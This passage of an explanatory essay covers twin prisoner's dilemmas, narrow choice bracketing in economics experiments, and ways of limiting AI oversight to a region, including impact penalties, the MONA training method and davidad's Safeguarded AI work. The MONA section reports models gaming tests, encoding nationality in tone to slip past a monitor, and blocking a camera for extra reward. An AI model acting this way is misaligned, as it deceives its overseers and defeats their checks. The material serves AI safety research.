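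But suppose the row contains two identical stretches of 101 cells, a million cells apart. For the first 50 steps, their middle cells always agree, although neither affects the other. Flipping a cell in one stretch makes the two stretches differ, whereas a different rule could have changed both middle cells in the same way. An agent with an identical copy elsewhere has to decide which of these changes resembles its own choice.

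### Identical programs

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a psychological twin who reasons exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms, can't communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. We can suppose both are copies of one deterministic program with the same input. The table gives the agent's payoff.

| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
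|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act that causes the best outcome. An intervention on the agent's act doesn't change the twin's act, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. So the agent and the twin both defect, and each gets $1,000.

Functional decision theory treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function that both copies compute. For each possible output, the agent supposes that the function returns it everywhere it runs, then chooses the output with the best results. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000, so the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe. If one calculator shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other will show the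 same, though no signal has passed between them.

The agent doesn't even need to be sure that the other program is a copy. Let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that otherwise its choice has nothing to do with the agent's. By functional decision theory, the advantage of cooperating is

q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Cooperation is better whenever q is above 0.001. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so moving the twin to another galaxy makes no difference if the payoffs stay the same. A region of space around the agent contains this counterfactual only if it includes every copy whose choice affects the payoff.

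A region made of variables works better, such as a causal graph with one variable for the function's output and arrows from it to both agents' acts. Those three variables and the payoff are enough to answer the question. But someone has to decide which programs compute the same function. Two copies on different types of computer chip presumably do, but it is less clear whether a program that cooperates only on weekdays counts as a copy on a Tuesday. Critch remarks in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that functional decision theory moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space into the space of algorithms.

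Supposing a different output also raises a logical difficulty. If the function outputs "defect", it does so necessarily, so supposing that it outputs "cooperate" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory is the lack of a good account of such suppositions. They consider the problem technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

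Schwarz is less optimistic in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a mathematical proof, anything follows from a false assumption, so supposing that the function cooperates when it doesn't would imply every possible payoff. He adds that philosophers understand suppositions about particular events at particular times fairly well, but a supposition about a function isn't limited to any time or place. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. If his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, an output of not having children might have meant that the son never existed. Under the theory, the son should therefore have children, even though his own birth is already settled.

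Schwarz thinks the twin should defect if she cares only about herself, because nothing she does affects the other room. He also questions whether followers of functional decision theory really do better, since that depends on their environment and on how one measures success. For a designer who wants cooperative agents, he recommends changing what they care about. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, an agent that values the twin's money as much as its own compares these totals:

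| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The agent defects | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |

Cooperating is now better in both columns, and ordinary interventions are enough to show this, but the agent's goal has expanded to include the twin's payoff. In this game, an agent defects if its goal covers only its own payoff and its counterfactuals cover only the effects of its own act. To make it cooperate, a designer has to extend either the goal or the counterfactuals.

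Extending the goal doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, where the agent has no twin to care about. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind the $1,000 in an open box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the predictor's model of the agent is in effect a copy of the agent's decision function, so the agent should leave the $1,000. Schwarz grants that the agent he would build would still take both boxes and usually find the closed one empty. He accepts this because he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours, where an agent would rarely meet accurate copies or predictors of itself.

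## What ignoring the outside costs

An agent that cares only about a region loses nothing by ignoring everything else. Ignoring the rest is a loss only to someone who cares about more than the region, such as an agent with wider goals that decides one region at a time, or a designer who gave an agent a narrower goal than their own. The size of the loss depends on how much the options differ outside the region, and on whether the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

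### A bound on the loss

Suppose that value is a sum, so that an option a is worth

V(a) = I(a) + O(a)

where I(a) is its expected value inside the region and O(a) is its expected value outside. Suppose also that no two available options differ by more than d in their value outside. The agent ignores the outside and picks a, the option with the highest I. If b is the option with the highest total, the agent loses

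V(b) − V(a) = [I(b) − I(a)] + [O(b) − O(a)]

Because a is the best option inside, I(b) − I(a) is at most zero. O(b) − O(a) is at most d, so the agent loses at most d. If a's inside value exceeds every other option's by at least g, the loss is at most d − g, or zero if g is at least d.

The total value outside the region doesn't affect this result, since only the differences between options matter. In the repaired donation case, the nets do better than the wish by 9 for the two children, and the options differ by up to 75 for future generations. A donor who ignores future generations could lose up to 75 − 9 = 66. The loss is exactly 66 if the probability that resources run out after a donation to the nets is 0.8.

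### Why the bound gives little comfort

The figure d has to include every effect outside the region, even one spread thinly over many people. Suppose 101 households can each buy a stove that saves the owner £3 a week, but whose smoke costs each of the other 100 households 5p a week. For each purchase, d is £5 a week. A household that considers only its own budget buys the stove. If they all do, each household saves £3 a week but loses £5 to the others' smoke, so everyone is £2 a week worse off.

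Effects can also spread over time. In the row of cells described earlier, flipping the middle cell of a region of 101 could affect up to 2t − 100 cells outside the region at step t, once t is above 50. If each affected cell can change the total value by 1 at each step, then by step T

d = (T − 50) × (T − 49)

This is 2,550 by step 100 and about 900,000 by step 1,000, while the flip can change the value inside by less than 100,000 over the same 1,000 steps. In three dimensions, the outside grows even faster. These are upper limits, and under the rule where each cell copies the majority, the flip may affect nothing outside. But an agent needs to know a lot about how the world works before it can rely on a small d. Kollin and colleagues, whose bracketing rules specify when an agent should set unclear effects aside, think people are unaware of most consequences of their choices.

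A powerful agent makes the problem worse, because d is the largest difference among the agent's options, and extra options can raise d but never lower it. Such an agent is also more likely to find the options with the worst effects outside the region, since taking resources from outside is often the best way to do well inside. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, an agent burns almost every cell in a region that its goal ignores. If its designer valued each 1 in that region ten times as much as a 1 elsewhere, the agent would destroy ten units of the designer's value for every unit it gained.

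### Two lotteries that lose ten pence

Ignoring the outside can cause a loss even when nothing crosses the boundary and the parts depend on unrelated chance events. The best evidence comes from research on money. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) contrasts narrow bracketing, in which a person assesses each choice separately, with broad bracketing, in which they assess the consequences of all their choices together.

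In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) asked people to make two decisions presented together. They adapted the problem from a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

| Decision | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: gain £2.40 | B: 25% chance to gain £10, otherwise nothing |
| 2 | C: lose £7.50 | D: 75% chance to lose £10, otherwise nothing |

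Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, so they tend to choose A and D. Adding the results of the two choices together shows that this combination is a mistake.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

B and C together have the same risk as A and D, plus a sure £0.10. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore prefer B and C, whatever they think of risk.

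Rabin and Weizsäcker recruited 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They told participants that the draws were independent and, in the versions with real stakes, that both decisions would count towards the payment. In one version, participants chose directly among the four combinations, with the amounts already added up.

| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | 53 | 28% |
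| Same amounts, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Amounts 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Real stakes, combinations shown together | 45 | 0% |

The fall from 28 per cent to 0 indicates that people chose A and D because they hadn't combined the decisions. In a survey of Americans with hypothetical stakes of up to $1,000, 66 per cent chose A and D when the decisions were separate, and 6 per cent did when they saw the combinations. In another problem in the survey, half the respondents chose a dominated pair when the decisions were separate, and 29 per cent still chose it when they saw the combinations. Narrow bracketing can't be the cause of that 29 per cent, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for it.

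The 28 per cent figure also doesn't measure how many people bracket narrowly. Another 40 per cent of the people playing for real stakes chose B and D, as a narrow bracketer who enjoys risk would. Rabin and Weizsäcker used a statistical model of the survey answers to estimate that 89 per cent of people bracket narrowly, but the model assumed that everyone had the same attitude to risk.

### Why the mistake is so general

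Rabin and Weizsäcker's first proposition shows that the mistake doesn't depend on treating gains and losses differently. It uses two quantities. The certainty equivalent of a lottery L, written CE(L), is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as L. The risk premium is the expected payoff that the person would give up to avoid the risk:

π(L) = E(L) − CE(L)

Let L + s be the lottery L with s added to every prize. According to the proposition, if π(L + s) and π(L) differ by more than δ, there is a pair of independent decisions in which a narrow bracketer will choose a combination that is worse than another available one by at least a sure δ. The result assumes only that the person can compare all lotteries, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for each lottery.

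To prove it, suppose that L + s has the larger premium. (If L has the larger one, swap their roles.) For a small amount ε, offer the person these two decisions:

- L + s, or a sure payment of CE(L + s) + ε
- L, or a sure payment of CE(L) − ε

Considering each decision alone, the person takes the sure payment instead of L + s, and takes L instead of the other payment. The person ends up with

L + CE(L + s) + ε

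The opposite choices would have given

L + s + CE(L) − ε

Both totals contain the same risk, so they differ by a sure amount. Because E(L + s) = E(L) + s, the opposite choices are better by

s + CE(L) − CE(L + s) − 2ε = π(L + s) − π(L) − 2ε

This is more than δ when ε is small enough, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose someone's utility for a prize of £x is √x. A lottery with equal chances of £0 and £16 has an expected payoff of £8 and a certainty equivalent of £4, so its risk premium is £4. Adding £9 to both prizes raises the expected payoff to £17 and the certainty equivalent to £16, so the premium falls to £1. If the person makes each choice separately, they will take a sure £4.01 over the first lottery, and the second lottery over a sure £15.99. Together, these choices give equal chances of £13.01 and £29.01. The opposite choices would have given equal chances of £15.99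 and £31.99, which is £2.98 more in either case. This happens even though the person is risk-averse throughout and never faces a loss.

The original experiment has the same structure, since D is B with £10 subtracted from every prize. Rabin and Weizsäcker's estimates from the survey imply that a typical person could lose about $183 in a single pair of decisions whose payoffs all fall between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500.

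Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider a person who values the total but gives some weight to how each decision turns out by itself. However small that weight is, some pair of decisions leads this person to a dominated choice, unless their utility function belongs to one special family.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

The special family has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that a person's premium for a lottery stays the same when every prize changes by the same amount. Among people who maximise expected utility, it consists of those whose utility is linear in money or has an exponential form such as

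u(x) = −e^(−rx)

where a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. Adding s to every prize multiplies the expected utility of every lottery by e^(−rs). The certainty equivalent therefore rises by exactly s, and the premium doesn't change. The two decisions in the proof can then no longer produce a loss.

Grant and Quiggin's homeowner could choose flood insurance without considering unrelated investments because the homeowner's utility function had constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Anyone with CARA preferences can likewise decide separately about independent risks. With any other smooth utility function, adding the same amount to every prize changes the risk premium for some lottery.

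The exception depends on the risks being independent. Suppose one lottery pays £10 if a coin lands heads, another pays £10 if the same coin lands tails, and a person with CARA preferences values each at £4. If offered £4.50 in place of each lottery, the person accepts both times and receives £9, although the two lotteries together would have paid a certain £10. An agent that considers two regions separately has the same problem when their fortunes offset each other, as with a farm that does well in wet years and another that does well in dry ones.

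*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) extends these results to people who sort their sources of income into groups. In the model, a person adds up the certainty equivalents of each group's total. When the risks can be related in any way, the person avoids dominated choices only if this procedure ranks options exactly as expected utility over total income would. When all the sources are independent, the person can also avoid dominated choices while keeping the groups separate, if the same CARA utility function applies to every group. Ke and Zhang also prove that merging groups makes dominated choices easier to avoid. For an agent that divides the world into regions, this is a reason to draw larger regions, though larger regions are harder to evaluate.

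### Testing for narrow bracketing directly

The lottery experiment can show that someone isn't bracketing broadly, but no pattern of answers could rule out narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed three experiments that could rule out either broad or narrow bracketing. About 100 people took part in each. They completed five rounds, some with one decision and some with two, and were paid only for the combined result of their decisions in one randomly chosen round.

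Some decisions appeared both alone and alongside another decision. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way in both cases, while a broad bracketer should choose consistently among the combined results, however the round divides them into decisions. Ellis and Freeman could therefore test for both patterns without knowing each person's preferences.

One experiment involved dividing money between two risky assets, and another involved dividing it between two strangers. The third involved buying imaginary apples and oranges, with a payment in dollars of

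0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

In one round, people had 30 tokens for a shop where each fruit cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2.

| Method | First shop | Second shop | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice in each shop alone | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | $15.96 |
| Best combination | 10 apples | 12 oranges | $17.56 |

This round involves no risk, and a purchase in one shop doesn't affect prices or budgets in the other. Deciding separately still costs $1.60, because the payment depends on the balance between total apples and total oranges, so it isn't a sum of separate values for the two shops.

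Across the three experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and 0 to 16 per cent made choices consistent with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman then adjusted for some models being compatible with many more patterns of choice than others, and found that narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of people, broad bracketing 13 per cent, and a mixture of the two 6 per cent.

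In the 2020 draft of the paper, the share of people classed as broad bracketers also varied by task, from 3 per cent for the assets to 10 per cent for the strangers and 28 per cent for the fruit. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may be more likely to combine decisions when a task looks like a problem to solve than when they are choosing what they like.

Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, found more partial bracketers than the earlier study did. They asked how much people would pay for a lottery, such as a 50 per cent chance of €10, either on its own or when they already held a risk that the lottery would exactly cancel. A narrow bracketer would pay the same in both cases, while a broad bracketer who dislikes risk would pay more for the lottery when it cancels the existing risk. Most estimates were close to fully narrow or fully broad bracketing, but a substantial share of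 people fell in the middle. Both studies found many people who ignore relevant information about their other choices.

### When deciding separately is worth it

People usually defend narrow decisions by saying that they save effort. Twenty decisions with two options each have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, but only 40 options to consider if each decision is made separately. Camara's result about agents with limited computing power gives this defence a theoretical basis, since it predicts that such agents will make decisions separately, which is a form of bracketing.

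This defence works when combining the decisions would take more effort than the gain is worth, so it can excuse losing ten pence in the lottery experiment. But if people were weighing effort against money, larger stakes should have led more of them to add up the results. Instead, more of them chose A and D when the hypothetical amounts were 100 times larger. *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing* (Koch and Nafziger, 2016) found that dominated lottery choices were associated with low cognitive reflection scores, which also suggests a mistake more than a deliberate saving of effort. The paper found a different explanation for narrow goals and budgets, which seem to help people control themselves. Someone with a weekly spending limit may do better than someone who always plans to make up for today's purchases next month.

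Repetition weakens the defence further. An agent that loses ten pence in each of 10,000 pairs of decisions loses £1,000, but it has to find a better rule only once, and that rule may be just as easy to apply. For small stakes, the agent can choose the option with the highest expected payoff in each decision. It then takes B over A and can never end up with a dominated combination, because a dominating one would have a higher expected total. For larger independent risks, it can use a single CARA utility function in every decision. Under either rule, the agent still makes each decision separately, but its attitude to risk stays the same across decisions.

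A shopper in either fruit shop needs one piece of information from outside it: how many extra oranges an extra apple is worth, given the best totals. If the shopper knows this rate is about 1.1, they will correctly buy only apples where the prices are equal and only oranges where an apple costs as much as 1.5 oranges, without thinking further about the other shop. Any rate between 1 and 1.5 leads to the same purchases, so a rough estimate is enough. But someone has to consider both shops to find the rate, and has to check it again whenever the prices or budgets change.

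## Whether oversight can be limited to a region

Someone who oversees an AI system has to approve or reject actions whose effects may reach places and times they will never examine. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for limited tasks and checks, so that the oversight target (the behaviour or outcome the overseer checks) covers only a region.

### Tasks that end

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky used a work of fiction to set out principles for a powerful but limited AI system that people might have to build in a hurry. One is that the system's task should be bounded in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort needed to complete it. His example of a task without such bounds is filling a cauldron, which an animated broom is told to do. If nobody says how long the cauldron must stay full, or that a 99.9 per cent chance of its being full is as good as 99.99 per cent, the broom floods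 the workshop.

Bounds in space and time give the overseer a finite set of results to inspect, and give the system no stake in what happens afterwards. A bound on knowledge limits the system to what the task requires it to know. A system designing a machine part, for example, doesn't need to think about its operators' minds, and what it learned about them might help it manipulate the operators. A bound on effort ends the search for a plan early. Yudkowsky argues for this because a very thorough search tends to find solutions that are extreme, often in ways nobody intended. He would apply the same bounds to every part of the system's thinking, so that it considers ten examples of something instead of all of them, or stops after five minutes.

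A local goal does not by itself limit how much an agent will do to achieve it. "The cauldron is full at noon" depends only on what happens in the workshop, but an agent that maximises its probability gains something from every extra precaution. Suppose the risk of failure is 0.1 per cent and each precaution removes nine tenths of what remains. The first precaution adds 0.0009 to the probability of success, and the fifth still adds 0.00000009. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success can stop before taking any of these precautions.

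*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, an essay on AI systems that people can correct, connects limited tasks with the way people plan. Someone decorating a flat may decide to hang some paintings and work out how to attach them later. A good tool solves that smaller problem without disturbing the rest of the plan. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back is a bad tool in a wooden building, even if it turns screws well. Someone who sends a friend out for yoghurt assumes that the friend won't spend their life savings. A limited task therefore comes with unstated conditions about everything outside it. The essay treats what counts as a side effect as an open problem, because the answer depends on how people divide their plans into parts.

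### Comparing the world with and without the system

A designer could try to penalise side effects in general instead of listing them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with modest goals that a powerful AI could achieve in terrible ways. It could filter the spam in one account by shutting down the internet, or destroy one person's cancer by destroying every cell in her body. They propose the utility function

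U = u − μR

where u is the AI's goal, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can get most of what is available without doing anything drastic. R has no limit.

Measuring impact requires something to compare the world with, and they choose the world in which the AI never came on. Let X be the event that a signal travels down a wire and switches the AI on, and let ¬X be the unlikely event that a random disturbance blocks it. The AI has a low impact if the world is much the same given X as given ¬X. The two can't be identical, since every physical event changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v is a combination of values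 for all of them, the penalty is

R = the largest value of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)| for any v

Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. Effects that it couldn't have predicted also don't count towards its impact. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter and this swings a close election, its impact is still considered low.

This formula is too lenient. Suppose there are 20 quantities that behave like independent coin tosses when the AI is off, so each of the 2²⁰ combinations has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI takes complete control of ten quantities, the largest change in any combination's probability is 2⁻¹⁰ − 2⁻²⁰, so the penalty is about 0.001 out of a possible 1. Adding up the changes for all combinations and halving the total would give a penalty of 0.999. But this version is too strict when there are a billion quantities,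 since moving each from a 50 per cent to a 50.1 per cent chance would bring the penalty close to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula might work, but they don't choose one.

They also consider measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. If no trace remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little effect on the world. Similarly, an AI would have a low impact if an observer 50 years later needed a lot of evidence to tell whether it had ever been turned on. The penalty should fall as the amount of evidence needed rises, but the paper's formula makes the penalty rise. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed earlier proposals and still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

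Even a good definition might leave the AI useless. News that it had done anything could influence economic policy or later AI research, so there may be no value of μ at which it does something helpful and nothing dangerous. One remedy is to exempt the AI's output. If the AI sends a message, the designer compares the resulting world with one in which a random process produced the same message. The penalty then discourages every other kind of influence, but doesn't make the message itself safe.

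Another remedy uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each AI's goal covers only what happens if the other is off, in which case the laser will miss and its own answer will have little effect. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement stops working if either AI can detect that the other is on, because it would then have to act on an assumption it knew was false.

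Yudkowsky, unlike Armstrong and Levinstein, would cap the impact penalty. Without a cap, a tiny chance of an enormous impact could outweigh everything else the system cares about, and anyone who could threaten such an impact might control the system. He also warns that a system told to reduce its impact as far as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died. Measuring impact against a world without the AI makes this mistake more likely, because the patient would have died in that world too.

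### Watching the edge

All of these measures require estimates about the whole world. In the row of cells from the discussion of counterfactuals, an overseer can protect everything outside a region by watching only two cells. Suppose an AI acts only within a region of 101 cells, and the overseer knows what the two cells just outside it would have done without the AI. If those two cells do exactly that, the AI hasn't changed anything farther away either, because any influence has to pass through them.

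An overseer who cares about everything can therefore still use a local check, as long as nothing bypasses the region's edge and the overseer knows what would have crossed it without the AI. Critch's exfiltration measures the first kind of failure. The most important limitation is that an AI that leaves the edge exactly as it would have been can't help anyone outside. Once it sends out a design or some advice, the overseer has to judge how that output will affect the world. Watching the edge puts this whole problem in one place, which helps if the output is small and simple.

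### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits the system's goal in time. The paper deals with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such systems sometimes earn high reward in ways their designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. A hack spread over several steps can be hard to notice because no single step achieves it.

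Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It resembles the function u′, which scored actions and observations by what they implied about distant facts, except that it depends on the overseer's beliefs instead of the agent's. The system can learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps.

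Like the work on path-specific objectives, the paper uses a causal graph to analyse incentives. It proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control later states and rewards. The MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence what the model learned to do in the first.

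In one task, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, even if they were easy. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a poor program could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The result held over ten training runs for each method. The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer, since otherwise it would have had little to learn, and they think this affected the training in subtle ways.

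In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor rarely penalised it. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It called a Welsh applicant's finances sound and raised doubts about an English applicant with the same income and expenses. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

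The monitor may have done little to keep nationality out of the text. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its effect and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still left nationality out. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

In a third experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes into the hole. If future rewards count in full, this increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, and a MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish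 the task. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon long enough for good performance and too short for hacking.

The overseer has to give approval without waiting for the outcome. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let an unchanging copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the first step. The model soon learned to hint at nationality in a way the copy picked up. If an overseer approves whatever turns out well, the system again has a reason to influence outcomes, which is the incentive the short horizon had removed.

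A system trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems more capable than those of early 2025, particularly where outcomes are hard to measure. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct.

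MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and the system cannot do serious harm within it. It is uncertain how small that is for a very capable system. MONA only removes an incentive from training, so a system that had acquired long-term aims in some other way might still pursue them.

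### Scoring a finite stretch of the future

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, proposed a way to check plans before a system carried them out. People and AI systems would build a model of the world that people could understand. The model would contain a set of probability distributions, as the donor's beliefs did in the discussion of bracketing. An AI could act on a plan only after a mathematical proof that the plan met certain safety conditions under every distribution in the set.

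The proposal depends on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, people can find understandable features of finite trajectories (limited stretches of the world's future in the model), each with a score of zero or less. It holds that if all the scores are close to zero, humanity is very likely to avoid extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The hypothesis also requires that some feasible plan can achieve such scores.

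The safety conditions can therefore be much weaker than a full account of what people value, provided they are strong enough to keep people alive. They would apply for a limited time, perhaps some decades, while researchers worked on a more ambitious solution. davidad thought a time limit could also prevent a system from locking in its own arrangements for the future. For an initial period, he would score only the difference the system's actions made, which again requires estimating what would have happened without them.

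His leading candidate for the features is the protection of boundaries like those that Critch described. For an AI that guards people's security, davidad has suggested a utility function that looks at two scores for each person i. One, bᵢ, is negative if something violates the person's boundary. The other, rᵢ, is negative if the person lacks a basic share of natural resources. The AI's utility is the lowest of all these scores:

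U = min(b₁, r₁, b₂, r₂, …)

This prevents the AI from harming one person to benefit many others. But if one person's score is stuck at −10, the AI gains nothing by preventing a violation that would put someone else at −9. A rule that went on to compare the second-lowest score, then the third, would avoid this problem.

Readers asked why davidad wanted a formal specification when people could judge plans themselves. He replied that people's informal judgements are inconsistent, and that laws had done much to reduce certain harms by drawing increasingly clear lines around them. He hoped the conditions would be short enough for many people to review.

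Davidad concedes that the approach probably couldn't ensure that people don't die of cancer, "because cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket" (quoted in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which he proofread). Intervening would conflict with protecting the boundary. The rule could cover violence and pandemics, which reach people from outside. It therefore distinguishes harms by how they arrive, not by how bad they are. The same tumour would involve a violation if a factory's fumes caused it, but not if an inherited mutation did.

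In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue, davidad divides morality into concern, respect and cooperation, following the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Boundaries fit most naturally under respect, but someone who wants an AI to cure cancer is also asking for concern.

### Harm beyond the checked region

A check on one region can push harm into another. Suppose an AI has to dispose of a factory's waste. Treating the waste costs £5,000, dumping it in a nearby river costs nothing, and taking it to a distant lake costs £1,000. Without any oversight, the AI uses the river. If the overseer checks only the river, the AI uses the lake. This is worse than no check if the lake is more fragile. The AI could also delay the harm until after the last inspection by storing the waste in barrels that will leak later.

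Armstrong and Levinstein would reply that their quantities come from all over the world, so a large change would show up in at least one of them. This helps with the lake only if the fish or the water there affect one of those quantities. For the barrels, an overseer could add a condition on the final state, such as requiring that no waste remain in storage. The condition is a proxy for everything after the deadline, so the overseer has to know which present facts will matter later. A MONA agent gets no reward from events after its current step, so it has no reason to arrange a leak for its own sake. It may still choose the barrels if they are cheap and the overseer doesn't foresee the leak.

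As in the Bit Universe, an AI with a local goal may seize resources elsewhere. It could take over the gas supply to keep one room warm. If a 99.9 per cent chance of success is enough, the AI no longer needs the gas supply, but a plan that includes seizing it still meets that threshold. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that the system prefer ordinary methods to unusual ones. An impact penalty would apply to the seizure wherever it took place. MONA removes the reward for acquiring something now for later use, unless the overseer approves. These measures address different problems, so a designer has reason to combine them.

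Several limited systems can also have a combined effect that none would have alone, like the households whose stoves filled the neighbourhood with smoke. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch that doesn't rule out similar problems.

A finite list of protected boundaries may permit a terrible future even if nobody violates them. One critic of davidad's proposal imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI has not intruded on anyone. A defender replied that if the AI had promised to support people, withdrawing that support would be a kind of theft, and so a violation. The guarantee of basic resources in davidad's utility function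 forbids the withdrawal more directly. But if the guarantee lasts 30 years, the AI can stop work in year 31. It would be useful to require that people can still look after themselves when the period ends.

The same critic pointed out that a surgeon crosses a patient's boundary for good reason. The defender answered that the patient has consented. This seems right, but whether an incision is a violation then depends on an earlier conversation, perhaps in another building, so the overseer has to check a region that includes that conversation. Stopping a murderer also crosses a boundary, without the murderer's consent. The defender considered allowing such crossings whenever they reduce violations overall, but disliked how close this came to adding up good and bad consequences. This rule would also require the AI to predict violations far from the one it was about to commit.

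These cases are objections to treating a list of boundaries as a complete morality, which davidad does not claim it is. The more serious problem for a temporary safety rule is that a system can satisfy every condition until the deadline and leave people helpless afterwards.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

From 2023 to 2026, davidad pursued related ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, where he directed a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other systems within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

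The plan changed as AI improved faster than davidad had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains why he cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the programme's help. In spring 2026, he handed the programme over to Nora Ammann and became an adviser.

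Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and machines. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million in total funding, that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The new plan keeps the idea of comparing the world with and without a system's actions. One of its example specifications is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing.

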